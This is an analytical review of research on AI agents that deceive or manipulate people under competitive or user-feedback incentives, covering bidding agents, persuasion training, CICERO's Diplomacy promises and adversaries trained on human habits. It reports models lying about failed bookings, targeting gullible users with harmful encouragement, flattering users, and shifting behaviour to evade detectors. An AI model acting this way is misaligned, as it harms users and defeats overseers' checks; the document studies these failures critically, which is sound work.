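In one scenario from *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other charges $6,500 but needs only 10. The client decides on the bids alone, so a developer who falsely claims to meet both conditions has an advantage over one who tells the truth.

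Suppose a false claim raises an agent's chance of winning by *g*, and winning is worth *V*. If the audience finds out with probability *s*, the agent loses *L*. The claim pays when

$$gV > sL$$

If the contract is worth $1,000 in profit and the claim raises the chance of winning it from 50% to 80%, lying adds $300 to the average profit. If one client in four finds out, the loss from being caught must exceed $1,200 for honesty to be more profitable. In most of these experiments nobody finds out, so *s* is zero and any persuasive claim increases the expected reward.

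If both developers exaggerate equally, each again wins half the contracts, so neither gains anything and the clients choose on worse information. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the audience bears most of the loss, and its results are not part of either agent's reward. Cooperation between the agents would not necessarily help, since they could cooperate by telling the same lie.

### Sales pitches, speeches and posts

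El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source text, a model wrote two messages. Twenty people, all simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each picked one, and El and Zou trained the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. El and Zou instructed the models in their prompts to stay faithful to the source.

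A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for five kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Preferred message | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
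| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

El and Zou correctly report an increase in 9 out of 10 cases. After training, 18 of the 20 figures were higher than before, and both exceptions were for disinformation in Llama's social media posts. The result depends on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, only 13 of 20 figures rose. Misrepresentation and populist language went up every time with both audiences, but unsafe encouragement and social media disinformation mostly went down with the second.

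The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen, a difference that chance could easily produce. Its social media disinformation rose by 189%, from about 17 posts to about 49, which is harder to attribute to chance. But "disinformation" here means only a number that is not in the source text. One trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, which certainly counts. However, the check would also flag a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere, and it would miss an invented fact with no number in it.

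### Did the false claims win customers?

Misrepresentation apparently accounts for few of the extra wins. After training with text feedback, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained model in 55.9% of comparisons, 5.9 points above an even split, while its rate of misrepresentation rose by 0.32 points. Even if each of those extra misleading pitches had gone from winning half its comparisons to winning all of them, that would explain only 0.16 points of the gain. Unless the checker missed most of the misleading pitches, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Qwen's misrepresentation rose after training on preferred messages even though its sales hardly changed, with a win rate of 50.08%.

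The paper's abstract makes the link between winning over an audience and deceiving it look tighter than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from Llama models trained by different methods. In the model with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. The abstract's election figures likewise combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism.

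The gain in sales carried over to people. Participants chose between pitches written by Llama before and after training, and picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This result is less certain than El and Zou's statistics suggest, because they treat every choice as independent even though only 38 people made them, about 24 each. Participants also never learned which descriptions were accurate, so the test shows that they preferred the trained model's writing but doesn't show whether they still would have if they had known which claims were false.

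*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger study with real people. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models that were trying to persuade them. In some conversations, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's opinion most, and the system sent that one. With open Llama models, this increased the change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. More factual claims persuaded people more, and conversations with more claims also tended to contain a larger share of errors.

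So selecting for persuasiveness can make a model less truthful even when lies are no more persuasive than true claims. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers experiments in the United States, Britain and India, measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how well they work. If false claims add little to sales, a seller would lose few sales by checking each pitch against the product description before publishing it.

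Competition still gives sellers a reason to keep training. El and Zou measured their gains against an untrained rival. When they matched the two kinds of trained model against each other, the models trained with text feedback had an average advantage of only 0.2 points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media. Once every seller has trained its model, most of the private benefit is gone, but each model still makes any false claims it learned during training.

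### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

The models in *Evolving Deception* revised their own written instructions, without any training. Any company could have an agent do this. Ying and colleagues set up 50 bidding contests like the one for the online shop, with six models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Each bidder was given its true costs and abilities. GPT-4o played both the client, which received only the bidders' statements, and an auditor, which compared those statements with the facts. After a contest, one of the bidders received the result, reflected on it and rewrote its strategy.

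Qwen's win rate rose from 0.12 to 0.56 where the instructions allowed deception, and from 0.08 to 0.44 where they didn't mention it. Qwen was already lying before the revision, so learning to lie doesn't explain the increase. With deception allowed, it made at least one false claim in 94% of contests before the revision and 98% after, and the average number of false claims fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82. It may have learned which lies mattered to the client, or how to write a better bid.

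The evidence for a drift towards deception is better in the contests where the instructions did not mention the subject. All six models already made many false claims in these contests, and they made slightly more after revising their strategies. GPT-5, for example, went from 3.46 false claims per contest to 3.92.

The starting figures are also puzzling. Before any revision, Qwen won 12% of contests as the first bidder and 2% as the second, so the client seems to have chosen nobody most of the time, although its instructions told it to name a winner. Part of the later rise may therefore come from bids becoming acceptable to the client at all. Ying and colleagues also provide a useful check on whether the same bids would have persuaded people. Two human experts judged 50 contests and agreed with the simulated client's choice 96% of the time.

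Ying and colleagues go further and call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In game theory, this means that once a population has adopted a strategy, a few newcomers with a different one cannot spread. Write π(*S*, *T*) for the score of strategy *S* against *T*. Then *S* is stable if, for every alternative *T*,

$$\pi(S,S) > \pi(T,S), \quad \text{or} \quad \pi(S,S) = \pi(T,S) \ \text{and} \ \pi(S,T) > \pi(T,T)$$

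To test for stability, one would fill a population with deceivers, add a few honest bidders, and let the successful strategies spread for many generations. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, one bidder revised once against a rival that did not revise. They deliberately used a single step to keep long-term drift out of the results, but a test of stability has to include that drift. Their result is closer to a naive learner's first update than to evidence of stability.

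Their comparison with honest strategies is even weaker. In a smaller experiment with ten scenarios and three models, Ying and colleagues still allowed deception but advised some agents to win by being the best option and warned them that being caught in a lie would ruin their reputation. These agents often won, and Gemini won every time, but they still said something false in about 40% of their turns. With this advice, Gemini and Kimi, a Chinese model, averaged more than five false claims per contest, against about 3.7 for agents without it. The researchers interpret the higher count as the rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The contests also didn't include reputations, so the agents did not face the consequence they were warned about.

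The agents then used their revised strategies in nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won all of them with strategies written under advice to deceive, while Qwen won 67% with its "honest" strategy. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers to new situations better than honesty does. But the "honest" agents also lied, so the comparison provides little evidence of how a truthful bidder would do.

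The agents' private reflections are more informative because they help show whether a false statement was a mistake. Under neutral advice, Gemini explicitly decided to deceive in 80% of cases and Qwen in 60%. When asked about their own statements afterwards, these agents identified every one that the auditor had marked as deceptive. Agents advised to deceive missed about 30% of the statements the auditor had marked, often describing them as ordinary tactics.

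### Finding the users who are easiest to please

An agent can also mislead an audience when it has no rival. When AI companies were becoming interested in training directly on users' ratings, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of training on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had already had safety training. In each cycle, they collected conversations and trained the model on them, treating those with a thumbs-up as good examples and those with a thumbs-down as bad ones.

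In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors and gave their ratings before finding out that the booking had failed, so the model learned to tell them that it had succeeded.

In another task, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some approved when it encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use. Even when Williams and colleagues made these users only 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from background descriptions that portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their habits while treating the other 98% properly. It also did this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

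This comes close to treating people as instruments. One model treated two groups of users in opposite ways, depending on what each group would approve of. Its good conduct towards the majority is therefore poor evidence that it gave their interests any weight, because those users approved of good advice and the model had already been giving it before this training. Neither fact would protect a user who began to reward worse behaviour.

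Ordinary safety measures did not solve the problem. Adding safety training data had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed, and with 2% of users susceptible they did not change at all. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model began talking users out of booking. It warned one user who wanted to go to an international film festival that subtitles could be tiring. Carroll (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about these results, compared the process to whack-a-mole, because as long as the incentive remains, each detector selects for behaviour that it cannot detect.

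All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues defended the simulation as realistic only for a minority of people. Six months later, a related problem appeared in a real product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A few expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so the company released it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

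The episode shows that real users' approval can favour a model that its own developer considers worse for them, both in training and in the trial before release. It is only partial confirmation, because the update combined several changes, and OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI also does not mention the model targeting susceptible users.

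Later data from another company suggest that the incentive persists. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In these conversations, the model most often agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and the user often sought more of this agreement. The model seldom invented things. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with potential for such distortion more often than to others, so a developer who trained on those ratings alone would reinforce such conversations.

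### Letting the audience find out

If agents mislead because the audience never learns the truth, one remedy is to let the audience learn more and make the agents' later success depend on what it learns. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tried this in a simulated marketplace where language models wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, merchants told to be honest still invented between 63% and 80% of the features they added. When simulated buyers were offered the same product with an honest listing or one padded with invented features, even the most sceptical of four models chose the padded one at least 80% of the time.

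The marketplace operator in this design cannot check the claims. It sees only complaints, which are unreliable, because some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied ones do. If a merchant misleads a share *H* of its buyers, the expected complaint rate is

$$D = p_{\text{det}}\,H + p_{\text{false}}\,(1-H)$$

where $p_{\text{det}}$ is the chance that a misled buyer complains and $p_{\text{false}}$ the chance that a satisfied one does. The operator then lowers the merchant's reputation *r*, a number between 0 and 1, by

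$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\; D-\tau)$$

and merchants with a lower reputation sell less. The constant *c* sets the overall severity. The threshold τ forgives the complaints that an honest seller would get anyway. The term λ*r* makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, since buyers examine their claims less closely and complain less often. With λ at 3.6, as in the experiments, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess of complaints as one with none.

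Suppose that 5% of satisfied buyers complain, 60% of misled ones do, and τ is 7.5%. An honest merchant has a complaint rate of 5% and is not penalized. A merchant that misleads a fifth of its buyers has a rate of 16% and is penalized for the 8.5 points above τ. A merchant could mislead about 4.5% of its buyers without penalty, because its complaint rate would only reach τ. When Yang and colleagues told language models to exploit this gap, the models went far above τ and lost their reputations.

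With the threshold, honest merchants kept all their sales. Without it, they kept only 89%. But the penalty by itself hardly changed what the merchants wrote. Those that invented features lost sales but kept inventing them, apparently without connecting the two. Buyers were better off only because fewer of them bought from dishonest merchants.

Merchants changed their listings only when Yang and colleagues added a short note after each fall in reputation. The note told the merchant to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them, but did not mention honesty. In a version that kept the lesson in the merchant's memory, the share of invented features fell by about 0.6 for Gemma and Llama, the two models that lied most, by 0.17 for GPT-4.1-mini, and by 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A general note given at the same times had no effect.

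Yang and colleagues call this honesty self-interested, and the version without memory supports them because the merchant went back to inventing features when its reputation recovered. They also attribute the change to the merchant's experience of losing sales, but this is less certain because they never gave the same note, at the same moments, to merchants that had not lost sales. When they showed a version of the note in every round, merchants became honest even where lying carried no penalty, so some of the effect may come from the note's wording.

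Self-interested honesty may be good enough for buyers as long as they keep complaining about lies, but they complain only if they notice them. Someone whose "waterproof" watch fails in the rain will complain, but someone who pays extra for a shirt falsely labeled "organic" may never know. Yang and colleagues found that their system breaks down when complaints about lies can't be distinguished from background noise. This is normal for claims that buyers can never check.

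The timing of the judgement also matters. A booking assistant that users rated after the trip would gain nothing by inventing a reservation. The later rating would do less to penalize the assistant that talked a user out of the film festival, because that user never learns that the booking failed.

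## Experiments with human participants

Language models played most of the buyers, voters and users in the persuasion experiments. Real people may be harder to exploit, because some will give up money to punish an unfair split. But people also have habits that a program can learn to predict, which could make them easier to steer.

### Playing against an extortioner

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 first-year biology students in Germany play 60 rounds of the prisoner’s dilemma for money. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents a round and mutual defection 10 cents. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 cents and the cooperator nothing. Each student faced one of four fixed programs, but the instructions did not say whether the co-player was a person or a computer.

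The programs played zero-determinant strategies. Two were extortionate, with factors of 3 (strong) and 1.5 (mild), and two were generous, with the same factors. Against all four, a student would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. The table shows, in cents per round, what both sides would then have earned and what the programs actually earned.

| Program | If the student always cooperates (program, student) | Program's actual earnings |
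|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 37.3, 19.1 | 19.2 |
| Mild extortion | 33.1, 25.4 | 20.8 |
| Mild generosity | 30, 30 | 23.5 |
| Strong generosity | 30, 30 | 23.7 |

Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortioners and 67.7% with the generous programs. The extortioners earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned 18% more than the extortioners. Excluding the €10 they got for attending, students made about 13 cents a round against the strong extortioner and 28 cents against the strongly generous program. When a student's cooperation rate was 10 percentage points lower, the strong extortioner earned 2.9 cents less per round and the student earned 1.1 cents less.

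Even after they had time to learn, the students cooperated less with the extortioners than with the generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortioners it rose from 30% to 40%, an increase that could be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, and fewer than one in seven always did.

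Hilbe and colleagues attribute the refusals largely to a wish for fairness, and more than half of the students wrote afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. A habit of copying the co-player's last move could also explain part of the result. Students cooperated 81% of the time after their co-player had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. The extortionate programs opened by defecting and never cooperated after mutual defection, so anyone who mostly copied the last move would have cooperated less with them, even without resentment. Some of the resistance may also depend on believing that the co-player is human, since it faded in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where people knew they were playing a program.

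Extortion also fails only if enough people refuse. Suppose each student had either given in by always cooperating or refused by always defecting. The strong extortioner would have earned 37.3 cents from each student who gave in and 10 from each who refused, so it would have earned more than the strongly generous program's 23.7 cents once about half of them gave in. A student who gives in earns 19.1 cents instead of 10 but makes extortion more profitable, so the extortioner's victims face a social dilemma over whether to refuse. In the evolutionary models, extortion failed instead because extortioners kept meeting each other.

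People also try to extort one another. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion succeeds only in games where it is part of a Nash equilibrium, and that in other games attempting it destroys cooperation. Unequal power helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could have a co-player replaced, and 13 of the 29 with this power became extortioners. They averaged 27.1 cents and their co-players 16.1. When the player with power did not extort, both averaged 22.1 cents.

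Rewards for winning also make punishment less effective. The human extortioners in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* earned less from the game than generous players did, and earned more overall only because of a €10 bonus for being competitive. Their co-players often defected in protest, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. An AI agent rewarded for its lead over a co-player, rather than for its own earnings, would have a similar reason to ignore the co-player's refusals to cooperate.

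### An adversary trained on human habits

The extortionate programs made no attempt to learn how people respond. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained agents that did. Reinforcement learning would have needed far too many games with real people, so they used a stand-in:

1. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a small network to predict each person's next choice from the earlier ones.
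2. They froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second agent, the adversary, to steer the network's choices.
3. They let the adversary face new people. In two of the three tasks, the frozen network followed each person's choices and passed its summary of them to the adversary.

In the choice task, people repeatedly picked one of two squares, and some picks earned a smiley face worth one cent. The adversary's goal was to make people favour one target square. Before each pick, it chose which squares would earn a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 76% for the network that simulated them.

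Simulations showed that the adversary rewarded the target until the person had settled on it, then assigned the other square's rewards to trials when the person was unlikely to choose it. The method depended on knowledge of people in particular. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm steered that algorithm to the target 73% of the time, but steered the network that imitated people there only 58% of the time.

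In the response task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which made up a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary was much more limited in this task, because it could change only the order of the symbols and received no information about the individual. The average number of errors rose modestly, from 9.5 to 11.7, but the adversary needed only a model of how people in general lose concentration to produce this increase.

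The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. Dezfouli and colleagues built their model of investors from 232 people who had played with a co-player that repaid at random, then trained two adversaries against it. They rewarded one for its own total earnings and penalized the other at the end of the game for any difference between its total and the investor's.

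The selfish adversary made high repayments at first, then cut them sharply. If someone sent only 4 units in an early round, for instance, the adversary might return 9 of the resulting 12, which encouraged larger investments later. In the last round it returned nothing. Against 209 people it earned significantly more than either the random co-player or the fair adversary.

The fair adversary repaid more, and its 155 investors sent more as the game went on. To equalise a single round in which the investor sends *x* units, the adversary must return

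$$y = 2x - 10$$

An investor who sends 10 units should get 10 back, leaving each side with 20. If the investor sends fewer than 5, no repayment can close the gap, because the investor already has more than the adversary. So the fair adversary also made generous early repayments to build trust, and later repaid roughly in proportion to the investment. It left a smaller gap between the two sides than the other co-players did.

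The selfish adversary fits the definition of instrumental treatment closely. Its reward left out the investor's earnings, it gained by changing what the investor did, and it stopped repaying when the investor could no longer respond. Judged only by the opening rounds, it would have seemed considerate. The fair adversary treated people much better, although its reward did not measure their welfare either. The fairness reward is the same whether both sides end a round with 15 units, because the investor sends 5 and gets nothing back, or with 30, because the investor sends everything and gets back half of the tripled sum.

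Both adversaries learned from the same model of human habits, so the same ability to steer people could serve different goals. The stakes were small, at one cent a unit, and each investor played only one game and could not warn the next investor. People might be more careful with larger sums or if they dealt with the adversary for longer.

### Bargaining with people who can walk away

In natural-language bargaining, a co-player can also end the negotiation. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items that added up to 10 points. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

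Lewis and colleagues first trained a network to imitate these conversations. It wrote fluently but compromised too readily, so they added two methods for pursuing a higher score. One was reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of the imitator. The other was look-ahead, in which the agent considered ten possible replies before each message, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the reply with the best average result. The table gives the agents' scores when bargaining with people, counting failed negotiations as zero.

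| Agent | Average points (agent, person) | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With look-ahead | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both additions was the only one to beat its human co-players, but it scored slightly less than the agent that only imitated people. It averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, but its overall score was lower because people walked away from more than two fifths of the negotiations, even though this left them with nothing. The frozen imitator had almost never walked away. Against it, the same agent had reached a deal 94% of the time and won by 8.3 points to 4.2. The agent often repeated the same demand in different words, which worked on the imitator but annoyed people.

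The agents also demanded things they did not want. In one conversation, only the hats were worth anything to the agent, but it first asked for the books as well. When the person refused, it "conceded" the books, took both hats and got the full 10 points, while the person got 6. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to, and note that the people in the training conversations were generally honest.

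They report many such cases but give no count and no comparison with the imitator, so it is hard to tell a learned tactic from a clumsy opening. The person in this example probably lost little. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent and 2 to the person, so giving both to the agent also produced the largest joint total. An honest request for the hats might have led to the same deal.

### CICERO and its promises

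Five years later, Facebook's parent company, Meta, built an agent for Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agent, CICERO, played 40 online games against 82 people who did not know they were playing with a machine. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its co-players, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

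Self-play alone would not have produced this result. Earlier agents that learned a version without conversation purely by self-play did badly among people, because they ignored the conventions that human allies expect. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore penalised departures from human play. In their planning method, each player *i* seeks the policy π that maximises

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

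Here *u* is the value the player expects, given the other players' policies, and τ is a network's imitation of human play. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when π matches τ and grows as π gives more probability to moves that people rarely make. A large λ keeps the policy close to human play. CICERO used a smaller λ for choosing its own moves than for predicting other people's, so it could depart further from human play when doing so raised its expected value.

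A language model trained on human games wrote the messages. To tie them to its plans, CICERO gave the model the moves it currently planned to make. It also gave the model the recipient's moves that would be best for CICERO, chosen from those the recipient seemed likely to make. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical or contradicted the plan. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the dialogue as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

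Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in a different survey also titled *AI Deception*, went through the game records and disputed this. They also quote a Meta researcher's claim that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab". In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany that it was ready. In another case it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. After a ten-minute technical failure, it explained its absence by saying that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

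CICERO's design helps explain how an agent built for honesty could do this. It revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could drop an intention that it had stated truthfully. The planner chose only its intended moves for the current turn, while a model that imitated people generated those for later turns. Another filter removed messages that would lower its expected score, partly to stop it from revealing an attack to the victim, so it could mislead by omission even when each message matched its plan. The girlfriend story looks like imitation of human chat, since it had nothing to do with any planned move.

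Park and colleagues call the North Sea promise premeditated because CICERO made it after planning the attack with Germany, which rules out a simple change of mind. But Bakhtin and colleagues say that CICERO did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of a game, so it is unlikely to have had a long-term plan to win England's trust. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) accepts that the developers aimed for honesty but still classifies CICERO as deceptive, because its definition depends on what a system leads others to believe. The North Sea message is deceptive under such a definition, regardless of how CICERO came to send it.

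Selected examples cannot show how often CICERO broke its promises. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games between people and CICERO, this time telling the players that a machine was taking part. CICERO won 20 of them. A program compared what players said they would do with their final moves, and the human players marked the messages they thought were lies.

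| | CICERO to a person | Person to another person |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged as broken commitments | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

By this measure, CICERO broke its word about half as often as people did but seemed twice as dishonest. The measure is rough, because only 51% of the flagged commitments in a checked sample had actually been broken, and the program could not detect a false promise of a general alliance. The percentages are also shares of all messages, most of which contain no promise, so the share of promises that were broken must be higher for both CICERO and people. Still, the figures do not suggest that CICERO was more treacherous than human players. Players may have been suspicious because they knew a machine was present, since by the end of a game they could usually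 tell which co-players were CICERO.

People also lied to CICERO more often than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that deliberate lies to CICERO made up 3.7% of all the messages people sent, and lies to other people 0.6%. But people sent more messages to CICERO. About 5.3% of their messages to CICERO were lies, compared with about 2.0% of their messages to other people. The researchers suggest that players expected CICERO not to hold a grudge.

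CICERO's promises, whether kept or broken, probably contributed little to its victories. In 180 games among copies of CICERO, the most useful form of communication added an average of 0.2 territories, which is not distinguishable from zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Persuasion might matter more in games with people, but CICERO was not very good at it. Its design does show that it proposed cooperation because of the expected benefit to itself. It took a co-player's likely response into account but placed no value on the co-player's success for its own sake.

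### Steering people towards a shared goal

An agent can use the same influence when both it and the human gain. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) studied a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players make and deliver soup for a common score. The agent learned entirely from recordings of people playing in pairs.

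The agent learned to put a plate next to its human co-player, who then served the soup from a spot closer to the delivery point. The recordings it learned from contained no example of this influence, only fragments of it. In one, a player picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter. In another, a player abandoned a task because a plate was within reach. Reinforcement learning can combine such fragments by passing the value of a good outcome back to the situations that led to it.

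In a second version, tomato soup was worth twice as much as onion soup, so people who treated all soups alike played badly. The agent learned to block someone heading for the onions and to return to its own work once they turned to the tomatoes. To do this, it kept an estimate of the person's current strategy, much as the adversary in the trust game did. In tests with ten people, Hong and colleagues' agents scored higher than agents that only imitated human play, and teams did better in the last quarter of a game than in the first.

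To check that the people had changed their behaviour, Hong and colleagues also paired the agents with a program that always fetched onions. This agent's advantage over the others then disappeared, so like the selfish adversary, it had succeeded through its co-player's responses. Unlike the adversary, it was rewarded with the team's score, so making the person less effective would have lowered its reward.

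A shared score reflects only the designer's measure of what is good for the team, so the agent would have hindered someone who wanted to make onion soup. Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword" because an agent with the wrong objective would steer people just as effectively towards a worse result. With only ten participants and a simple kitchen, the experiment shows that an agent can learn this kind of influence, but not how people would respond to it over weeks of working together.

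### Newer models and less guarded people

People may treat newer language models differently from these older agents, which were easy to recognise or dislike, because the newer models write well. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or with another person. Players got 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got none. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

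Without conversation, people cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with a person, though this difference had faded by the last games. Earlier studies, by contrast, had often found that people cooperate less once they know they are facing a machine.

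They also seemed less wary of the model than of a human co-player. With a human co-player, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which an estimated 40% of participants used. With the model, none used it, and 40% cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% of those who played a person. Participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but when the co-player defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

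This trust suited their co-player, GPT-5.2, which opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. That also makes the participants' strategies hard to estimate, because someone who would have retaliated looks just like an unconditional cooperator if the co-player never defects. If the estimate is right, however, an agent that defected in every round against an unconditional cooperator would earn 37 points instead of 30 and leave that person with nothing. An agent trained to maximize its own score would therefore gain by identifying these people, as the models trained on user ratings did with their most susceptible users.

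AI persuasion has also changed since CICERO, which succeeded about half as often as people when it tried to change another player's move. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) describe language models that were more persuasive than people who had an incentive to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more persuasive in political conversations.

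The newest bargaining agents have tactics that would have helped Facebook's agent against the people who walked away from it. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu (2026) trained a seller that faced several buyers. It learned to name a high price early so that later offers would stay near it, and to probe for the buyer who would pay most. Such a seller loses little when one buyer refuses if another will pay, an advantage similar to that of the players who could have a co-player replaced. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained to push sellers towards their lowest price also kept most of its gains against sellers with hostile personalities.

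Scores against other language models can be misleading about how an agent will do with people. Facebook's toughest agent scored nearly twice as many points as a model trained only to imitate human negotiators, but it did slightly worse than that model when each negotiated with people. Tests against a simulated co-player that seldom walks away in anger don't show how much an agent would lose by provoking a person.

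### When refusal protects people

An agent that trained directly on people like the German students would have some incentive to become generous, because generosity earned it more, even if it placed no value on their earnings. This protection would last as long as people could see unfair treatment early enough to punish it. An agent can avoid punishment, as the selfish adversary did in the trust game by giving people good reasons to continue until it no longer needed them to.

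The selfish adversary needed only a model of human habits to find this strategy, and that model was built from just 232 people playing ten rounds each. A company with records of millions of negotiations could build a far more detailed one. However, people in real markets, unlike the investors, can ask how a seller treated its earlier customers. Repeating the trust game and showing each investor the repayments that earlier investors received, including those in the last round, could measure the value of this information. An adversary trained on these investors would have to balance what it gained at the end of one game against the trust it lost in the next.

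Software could also help people notice bad offers. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) identifies Diplomacy proposals that are likely to be deceptive by using the part of CICERO that estimates rewards. A tool like this needs a reliable estimate of what each side stands to gain. The fixed rules of a board game make that possible, but someone negotiating a salary or rent seldom knows what the other side would accept.

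## Pricing software in real markets, and current AI agents placed together

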